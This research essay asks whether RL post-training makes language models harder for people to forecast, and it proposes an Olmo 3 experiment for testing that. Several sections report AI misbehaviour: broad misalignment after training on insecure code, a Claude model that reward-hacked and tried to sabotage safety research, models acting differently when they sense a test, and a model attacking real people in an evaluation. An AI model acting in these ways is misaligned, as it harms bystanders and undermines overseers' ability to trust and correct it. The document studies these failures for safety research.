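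These effects are small. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of 0.14 means a random score from the base model beats a random score from the reasoning model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

However, the gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people.

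Post-trained models may score worse partly because they put nearly all their probability on a single answer, while people's answers vary. To check whether this was the whole explanation, Binz and colleagues counted how often a model's likeliest answer matched the person's, a measure that extra certainty alone wouldn't lower. The post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so their likeliest answers had changed as well as their confidence.

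Another result suggests that the cause is what models are post-trained to do. Centaur, a model given extra training on people's responses in earlier experiments, became better at predicting people in new experiments, by 0.28 on average. More imitation of people made the model more human-like, as the synchronisation argument would suggest.

The study measured how well models predict people, and people may not have the same trouble predicting models. Someone who predicts a model's behaviour by asking what a person would do should do worse as the model becomes less human-like. But they can also ask what the correct answer is, since developers often train models to give it.

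In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Suppose a base model imitates people so well that it answers 10 cents 60% of the time and 5 cents the rest of the time, while a reasoning model always answers 5 cents. A forecaster who knows these rates would have an average Brier score of 0.24 for the base model and 0 for the reasoning model. The less human-like model is easier to predict here, at least for someone who can solve the puzzle.

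The results also can't show how much of the gap comes from RL. Instruction tuning usually includes a lot of imitation, but the model imitates ideal answers rather than ordinary people. Copying a careful expert's dialogues may make a model less like the average participant, even without RL.

### Variation between runs

Reasoning models don't always settle on one answer as neatly as in the puzzle. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much of a model's error comes from consistent mistakes and how much from variation between runs. They split the error as

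error = bias² + variance,

and define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its average answer is right and all its error comes from variation.

Error-incoherence is easy to mistake for a measure of unpredictability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each run. With the Brier version of the split, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), which equals the noise floor. Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p.

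| Chance of a correct answer | Error | Variance (noise floor) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that improves from 50% to 90% on this question becomes more incoherent by this measure but much easier to forecast. Error-incoherence describes what a model's failures are like but not how common they are, which a forecaster also needs to know.

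Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, which could explain part of this, so they also split the runs on each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

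That comparison is more relevant to forecasting because the amount of error hardly differs. If two sets of runs are wrong equally often, the set with higher error-incoherence varies more between runs and has a higher noise floor. A model that reasons for an unusually long time may therefore be harder to predict, even for someone who knows its accuracy.

Unlike reasoning that happened to run long, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, possibly because it gave the models more chances to catch their own mistakes. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced it, with the variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But an agent can't use averaging once it has taken an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

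Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence was about the same as that of smaller models or higher, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall, so the result on the hardest questions doesn't mean they were harder to predict.

In a simplified experiment by Hägele and colleagues, imitation training did not prevent error-incoherence from rising over a long run of steps, even though the models copied each step well. The researchers trained the models to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models then took many steps in a row, each starting from where their last one ended. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but they reduced their consistent error faster than their variation.

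All the commercial and Qwen3 models ran with reasoning turned on, so the main results can't show what RL did. RL trains models to reason at length, which could increase variation between runs, but it may also teach them to correct themselves. Separating these effects would require training one base model by imitation and by RL on the same tasks, as in the experiment described in the next section.

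### Insecure code

Imitation training has also produced a well-known surprise in AI safety research. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. This was ordinary supervised training, which rewarded the model only for matching the examples.

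The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways that its developers hadn't intended, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

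The insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model didn't become broadly misaligned in the same way. Training on secure code didn't cause the effect either.

GPT-4o had already gone through post-training, so earlier RL might have been partly responsible. But the researchers found the same effect in a Qwen base model. After training on the examples, it answered every question with code, much as one would expect from the imitation argument. The researchers therefore had to put their questions inside a web program, and the model then gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. They urge caution about the exact rates, because insecure code and misaligned answers were hard to tell apart in this format.

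Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describing a survey they ran before publishing to test whether experts could have predicted the result. They gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler.

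Mixing real and invented results helps to prevent hindsight bias, because respondents who knew what happened might persuade themselves that they would have expected it. The invented results also provide a comparison, since someone who finds everything surprising will rate them as surprising too.

The survey is still weak evidence of how badly experts would forecast. Evans calls it "a little survey" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and the announcement that Boing Boing quotes gives neither the number of respondents nor their ratings. Respondents also rated how surprising the result was instead of giving probabilities. Someone who gave the result a 1% chance and someone who gave it 20% might both call it highly surprising, but their forecasts would have very different log scores.

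The synchronisation theorem covers only text like the training text, so emergent misalignment doesn't contradict it. A forecaster who had read all 6,000 examples could have predicted that the model would write insecure code. The examples contained nothing about ruling the world, so predicting that answer required guessing how the model would generalise.

Evans's tentative explanation rests on such a guess, about what sort of author would write the examples. Suppose that, in the text a model learned from, broadly malicious authors are 100 times as common as authors who are kind and honest except when they sabotage code. Both kinds would write the examples, so the examples don't change that ratio, and the model should nearly always behave like the broadly malicious author. This applies the imitation argument to a whole personality, and a forecaster who had thought of it in advance might have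 been much less surprised. But it can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations are hard to test against each other because they rest on different models and data. It also reports that the type of misbehaviour depends on the training examples. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate of misaligned answers would miss that difference.

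Some of what surprised people may be predictable from the model's internal activity. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that this activity in response to a question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned the model's answers to that question would be afterwards. Forecasters who see only the training examples don't have that information.

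RL can produce the same kind of surprise. Evans told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Anthropic used RL to train a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which had loopholes that let it score well without doing the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. In both cases, training on a narrow task changed how the model behaved elsewhere. These cases don't show whether imitation or RL does this more often, and researchers are more likely to publicise surprising failures than training that goes as expected.

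## How to compare imitation-trained and RL-heavy models

Testing whether RL makes a model harder to predict requires people to predict the behaviour of two models that differ in little besides their training. None of the studies so far has done this. The experiment proposed below mostly combines methods that those studies used separately.

### One family, saved at every stage

Suppose people predict the behaviour of one company's reasoning model less accurately than that of another company's older chatbot. RL might be the reason, but the products also differ in size, training text, hidden instructions, tools and safeguards, and people may have had more practice with one of them. Companies disclose too little for an experimenter to adjust for all these differences, and they may update a product during the study. Some models that anyone can download have no released base model to compare them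 with, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B.

The Allen Institute for AI's own Olmo 3 family suits this purpose much better, because the institute released the model after every training stage, along with the training data. These are the relevant versions.

| Version | Starts from | Training it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Base (32B) | Random numbers | Next-word training, including some instructions and thinking traces |
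| Think SFT (32B) | Base | About 2.3 million supervised examples to copy |
| Think DPO (32B) | Think SFT | Preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers |
| Olmo 3 Think (32B) | Think DPO | 750 steps of RL |
| Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) | Olmo 3 Think | More of the same RL, up to 2,300 steps |
| RL-Zero (7B only) | 7B base | RL, with no supervised examples |

The three main groups of forecasters would each predict one version: the base model, Think SFT or Olmo 3.1 Think. A fourth group should predict Think DPO. RL started from that version, so comparing it with Olmo 3.1 Think isolates the effect of RL. Comparing Think SFT with Olmo 3.1 Think would also include the effect of preference tuning.

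The 750-step version offers a further check. If RL makes a model harder to predict, the model should usually be harder to predict after 2,300 steps than after 750. A program can forecast the 750-step version's behaviour with little effort, so that version doesn't need its own group of people to predict it.

Experimenters should also record exactly which files they used. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses many of the Olmo checkpoints, identifies each one by a code that changes if the files do. The experiment could be repeated on another open family, Apertus 1.5 8B, in which RL comes before preference tuning, according to Laubrock's list of its stages. If RL has the same effect in both families, the effect is probably not due to RL's place in the sequence.

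### Whom the model imitates

In the Olmo 3 comparison, Think SFT imitates RL-trained models more than it imitates people, and no choice of questions can fix this weakness. Most of the thinking traces it learned to copy came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models trained with RL. If people forecast Think SFT as badly as they forecast Olmo 3.1 Think, the cause might be habits that RL produced in the models it copied.

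A stricter experiment would train three copies of one base model on the same mathematics problems:

- The human-imitating copy learns from solutions that people wrote.
- The RL copy writes its own solutions, and a checker rewards correct answers.
- The RL-imitating copy learns from the RL copy's correct solutions.

If people predict the human-imitating copy better than the RL-imitating one, the difference comes from whose solutions each copy imitated, since both learned by imitation. If they predict the RL-imitating copy better than the RL copy, trial and error itself made the RL copy harder to predict.

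The problems need to be chosen carefully, because RL can only reward what the model already does occasionally. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. An RL copy that has learned nothing behaves like the base model, so people would forecast the two equally well. The experimenter should check that RL changed the model's behaviour before recruiting participants.

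Copies trained with partial credit should also count as a separate treatment from copies trained with all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues found that partial credit for getting closer to a goal can teach a model to do things it almost never did before, so a copy trained this way might surprise forecasters more.

Training new models costs much more than downloading Olmo 3, so it makes sense to run the Olmo 3 comparison first and train new models only if the result depends on whose outputs Think SFT was trained to imitate.

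### Questions that a base model can answer

A base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so the experimenter should put three or four solved examples before the real question, in the same layout, and give every version exactly the same text. The post-trained versions should then answer again in the chat format they learned during training, because an unfamiliar layout could make them behave oddly. If the versions rank differently in the two formats, the ranking reflects the format and can't be attributed to training alone.

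Some answers from the base model will still be unusable. It is better to keep every run and let forecasters assign a probability to "no usable answer", because discarding these runs would make the model look more consistent than it is. For example, if the model picks A in 45% of runs, B in 15%, and writes something irrelevant in the other 40%, dropping the irrelevant answers raises the apparent rate of A to 75% and lowers the noise floor for "will it pick A?" from 0.248 to 0.188.

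The questions should include some kinds that the model practised in post-training and some that it didn't. For most models, experimenters have to guess which are which, but Olmo 3's training data is public. Ettinger and colleagues removed a test question from their training data if at least half of its eight-word sequences also appeared in a training example, and an experimenter could use the same rule to find near-copies. The rule will miss new problems of a familiar type, so the experimenter also has to compare the types of question. Olmo 3's RL covered mathematics, programming, precise instructions and general chat. Asking which of two invented words sounds more like English would be a fair example of a type outside those four.

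Questions about language and reasoning are also worth including because Binz and colleagues found that post-training moved models furthest from human behaviour in these two areas. If people forecast a model's behaviour by imagining what a person would do, their forecasts should lose the most accuracy there.

### Success, answers and actions

Each target needs its own set of questions and its own results.

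Multiple-choice exam questions work well for testing whether people can predict a model's success, since a program can mark them. Questions with no correct option, such as which of two job offers someone should accept, are better for testing whether people can predict the model's answers, because people can't do well just by solving the problem and assuming that the model will too.

For actions, forecasters should predict one clear event, such as whether the agent asks before deleting a file. The agents can come from Olmo 3's second line of post-training, Instruct, which has SFT, DPO and RL stages and includes many tool-use examples in its supervised data. The base model will probably use tools too poorly to take part, but it can read a written description of the same situation and choose between two actions. Its results shouldn't be averaged with the agents', because it would be describing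 an action rather than taking one.

### Keeping accuracy from deciding the result

RL usually improves accuracy, and a model that is nearly always right is easy to forecast. The lunar landing study controlled for this by giving both pilots the same success rate. Ettinger and colleagues' results show where Olmo 3's accuracy is already close to equal before and after RL. The figures are percentages correct for the 32B Think line.

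| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

MMLU is the best starting point because accuracy hardly changes from one version to the next. On IFBench, accuracy nearly doubles, so a change in how well people forecast could come from that alone. To use a test like IFBench, an experimenter can choose a subset of questions on which the versions have the same average accuracy. The experimenter should use one set of runs to choose the questions and a fresh set to score the forecasts. Otherwise, the subset will favour questions on which a version happened to do unusually well or badly,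 and the versions' accuracies will differ again in the fresh runs.

Matching the versions question by question as well would be a mistake. Suppose one model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, while another has a 50% chance on every question. Both are right half the time, but their noise floors are 0 and 0.25. Keeping only questions on which the two have equal success rates would remove this difference, which the experiment is meant to detect.

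### Repeated runs

Each version should answer each question about 20 times, which gives a usable estimate of the noise floor once the experimenter corrects for the limited number of runs. With 200 questions, each version gives 4,000 answers. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during RL, so a reasoning version might generate about 40 million tokens. Agent tasks take longer, so five runs of each may have to be enough.

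Ettinger and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 during RL but tested their models at 0.6. The lower temperature may increase repeatability more for some versions than for others. Repeating part of the experiment at 1.0 would show whether a difference in the noise floor comes from the models or the temperature setting.

RL does not always lower the floor on prediction error. Clay and colleagues report that training on random rewards made a model's output more varied when the prompts covered many topics, but could make it more consistent on a narrow set of prompts that the model already answered well.

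### What forecasters see

Each person should forecast only one version, so that they don't carry over what they learned about another, and every version should have the same neutral name. Researchers should randomly assign each person to see none, five or 20 of that version's past answers. These should be answers to randomly chosen questions other than the ones being forecast, and the questions should be the same for every version. For a reasoning model, people should see only the final answers, because 20 traces of 10,000 tokens each are too long to read.

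The number of examples forecasters see matters because the competing arguments imply different effects. If imitation makes models easier to predict because people already know how people write, its advantage should be greatest when forecasters have seen no examples. Any advantage from RL making answers more regular should appear only after forecasters have seen enough answers to notice the regularity.

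On success questions, all participants, including the group that sees no examples, should also learn the version's overall accuracy, because the experiment is about how people tell cases apart.

A comparison would benefit from forecasts by members of the public, people who work with language models, and computer programs. The public's forecasts show how well ordinary users will do, and comparing them with those of people who work with the models shows whether experience helps. The lunar landing study suggests it may not. Programs show how much anyone could have learned from the same evidence. Experts could also discuss their forecasts before settling on a number, or trade on them in a prediction market. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions prediction markets and structured ways of questioning experts as promising methods that researchers have hardly tried.

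The binarized payment rule from the mathematics experiment works here too, but the prize has to be large enough for people to care about forecasting accurately. If all of someone's forecasts are 20 points away from the true rate, their chance of winning falls by only 0.2² = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. That error costs them an average of 4 cents with a $1 prize and 40 cents with a $10 prize. People who forecast an erratic model will also lose more often through no fault of their own, so the experimenter should wait until the end to announce winnings, to keep bad luck from discouraging anyone partway through.

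### Reading the results

Excess loss should be the main outcome, and every table should also report the noise floor. RL could lower one and raise the other, and their sum alone would hide both changes.

Comparing excess losses can mislead, though. When two versions have the same overall accuracy r, the noise floor and the variance of the success rate across questions add up to r(1 − r) for both. If RL makes a model more consistent on each question, the noise floor falls and the variance across questions rises by the same amount. The excess loss of a forecaster with no insight rises by that amount too.

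In this example, a model is right 60% of the time both before and after RL. Before RL, it has a 90% chance of answering each question in one half of the set correctly, and a 30% chance for each question in the other half. After RL, it answers the same 60% of the questions correctly in every run and always fails the rest. A forecaster gives every question a 0.6 probability of being answered correctly, for both versions.

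| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 0.15 | 0 |
| Excess loss of always saying 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.24 |

This forecaster's excess loss has nearly tripled, although they know as much as before. The experimenter should therefore also report the share of this no-insight loss that people avoided. If people's excess loss was 0.06 before RL and 0.16 after, they avoided a third of the no-insight loss both times, so their loss rose because there was more to understand about the model, even though they understood it as well as before.

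With that in mind, these are the main patterns that the comparison between an imitation-trained version and an RL-trained one could produce.

| Noise floor after RL | Excess loss after RL | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | RL makes the model easier to predict |
| Lower | Higher, but people avoid the same share | The model is more consistent, and people understand it as well as before |
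| Lower | Higher, and people avoid a smaller share | The model is more consistent but less like what people expect, as the imitation argument predicts |
| Higher | About the same | RL makes the model more erratic, and better forecasting can't fix that |
| Higher | Higher | Imitation makes the model easier to predict in both respects |
| Same as Think SFT, different from the base model | Same as Think SFT, different from the base model | Becoming an assistant matters more than RL, or Think SFT inherited its habits from the models it copied |

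In the third pattern, either model could have the higher total loss. The total matters to a user who wants good forecasts today, but the excess matters more to someone designing training for users, because practice might remove it. Results by number of examples would help show whether it does. If the excess disappears after 20 answers, the model was only unfamiliar, but if it remains, people find the model hard to learn.

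### How many people

Suppose people are right about 70% of the time when forecasting one version and 65% when forecasting another. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula. The number of independent forecasts needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370.

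It would be far too expensive to recruit 1,370 people for one forecast each. But 20 forecasts from one person are worth less than 20 from different people, because someone who is too optimistic on one question is likely to be too optimistic on the next. If the correlation between a person's forecasting results is 0.05, the number has to grow by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

That makes about 2,675 forecasts, or 134 people, for each version, and 536 people for all four. Even a correlation that seems negligible has nearly doubled the required sample size.

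Questions cause the same problem. One question may happen to suit people's assumptions about Think SFT and clash with their assumptions about Olmo 3.1 Think, and everyone who gets that question will be affected. Using the same questions for both versions cancels out whatever makes a question easy or hard to forecast for both, but it can't cancel this. If the part that remains adds a correlation of 0.05 between forecasts of the same question, the variance of the difference between the two versions is roughly

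0.4375 × (0.095/P + 0.05/I),

where P is the number of people per version and I is the number of questions. The 0.095 is 0.05 for differences between people, plus the remaining 0.90 spread over 20 forecasts. For an 80% chance of success, the result must be no more than (0.05/2.8)², or about 0.00032.

| Questions | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 50 | No number is enough |
| 100 | About 415 |
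| 200 | About 200 |
| 400 | About 160 |

With fewer than 69 questions, recruiting more people cannot make up for the shortage. A sensible plan would use 200 questions and give each person a random 20.

These figures are for the percentage of correct forecasts, which is easy to picture but shouldn't decide the result because it depends on the noise floor. If a model says yes in 70% of runs, nobody can predict it correctly more than 70% of the time. For excess loss, each version needs about 15.7 × s²/d² independent forecasts, where s is the standard deviation of the corrected excess loss and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s is 0.2 and d is 0.02, that is 1,570 forecasts per version, before the same adjustments for people and questions. Only a pilot study can supply s and the two correlations.

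Showing that the effect of RL depends on how many examples people see means detecting a difference between two differences. Detecting a 5-point difference of this kind takes four times as many forecasts in total as detecting a simple 5-point difference. The experimenter should therefore state the main comparison in advance. The obvious choice is Think DPO against Olmo 3.1 Think, with five examples. The other comparisons can then suggest what to test next, and readers will know that the experimenter didn't pick the main result from a dozen because it was the most striking.

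### Forecasters who are used to chatbots

Most people's idea of a language model comes from assistants that have already been through RL. They may predict a base model's behaviour badly because they have never used one. RL-trained models would then look more predictable only because people are more used to them.

If the base model's disadvantage is large among people who use assistants every day and small among people who rarely do, familiarity is a likely cause. In that case, the disadvantage should also shrink as people see more examples. Researchers can measure chatbot use with one question, which should come after the forecasts so that it doesn't remind people of a particular product.

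### Questions that are too easy

On the MATH problems, every post-trained version of Olmo 3 Think is right about 96% of the time. The base-rate score is only 0.04, so nearly all forecasters will look excellent. An experiment with such questions will find no difference between the versions, and a careless reader may conclude that RL doesn't matter.

This failure is easy to spot in the results because the no-insight forecaster does almost as well as everyone else for every version. The pilot should remove most questions that all versions get right in every run. It should keep some, since real users ask easy questions too, and people may wrongly expect a model to answer them incorrectly.

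### Different penalties for leaving the starting model

RL-trained models also differ in how far developers let RL move them from their starting point. As Clay and colleagues note, the usual penalty measures distance from the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, so even a strict penalty doesn't keep the model close to human text. Ettinger and colleagues used no such penalty for Olmo 3 and describe omitting it as common practice.

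If an experimenter compares Olmo 3 with a family that did use a penalty, a difference between them may say more about the penalty than about RL. With open models, it is possible to measure how far each one moved. The trained model writes many answers, and the experimenter averages

log π(answer) − log π₀(answer),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and its starting model give to the whole answer. This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If excess loss rises with this distance in every family, the distance probably explains the result better than the presence of RL does.

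The same measurement can compare imitation with RL, since training on supervised examples also moves a model away from its base. If the human-imitating and RL copies have moved equally far from their shared base model and people still predict the RL copy less accurately, the penalty can't explain the difference. Training the RL copy several times with different penalties would be a more direct test, but it would take more compute.

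### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Forecasters would then be learning to predict its behaviour in tests, which may not be the behaviour of interest.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic, which counts only transcripts where the model's internal activity links its awareness of a test to a particular choice. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema points out, what Anthropic has published doesn't make clear how large the effect on the model's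 behaviour is, or even its direction.

A comparison of training methods can mislead if one version of a model detects tests more often than another. Suppose an RL-trained agent deletes files without asking in 2% of obvious tests and 20% of real jobs. People who have seen its test record forecast 2%. On more tests, that forecast has no excess loss and the noise floor is only 0.02, so the agent looks very predictable. On real jobs, the same forecast has an excess loss of 0.03 and understates the risk by a factor of ten.

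One way to detect this is to prepare each agent task in two forms, one that looks like a test, with a tidy set-up and an obvious temptation, and one that is as cluttered as real work. Anthropic has built realistic evaluation scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If the RL-trained version behaves differently in the two forms and the imitation-trained version doesn't, the experimenter has found the problem. Some forecasters should then see examples in one form and predict behaviour in the other, which is closer to what a customer does after reading a safety report. Realistic tasks are only a partial remedy, because Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

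Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is easier but less reliable, because a version that never mentions a test may still have detected one. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

An experimenter should keep the runs in which the model mentions a test, score the forecasts on all runs, and report separately how people did on the runs with and without such remarks. Discarding these runs could leave almost no data for a model like Mythos 5.2, and could also remove the behaviour that matters most. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Claude model, during a cybersecurity evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with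 the task. In replays, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
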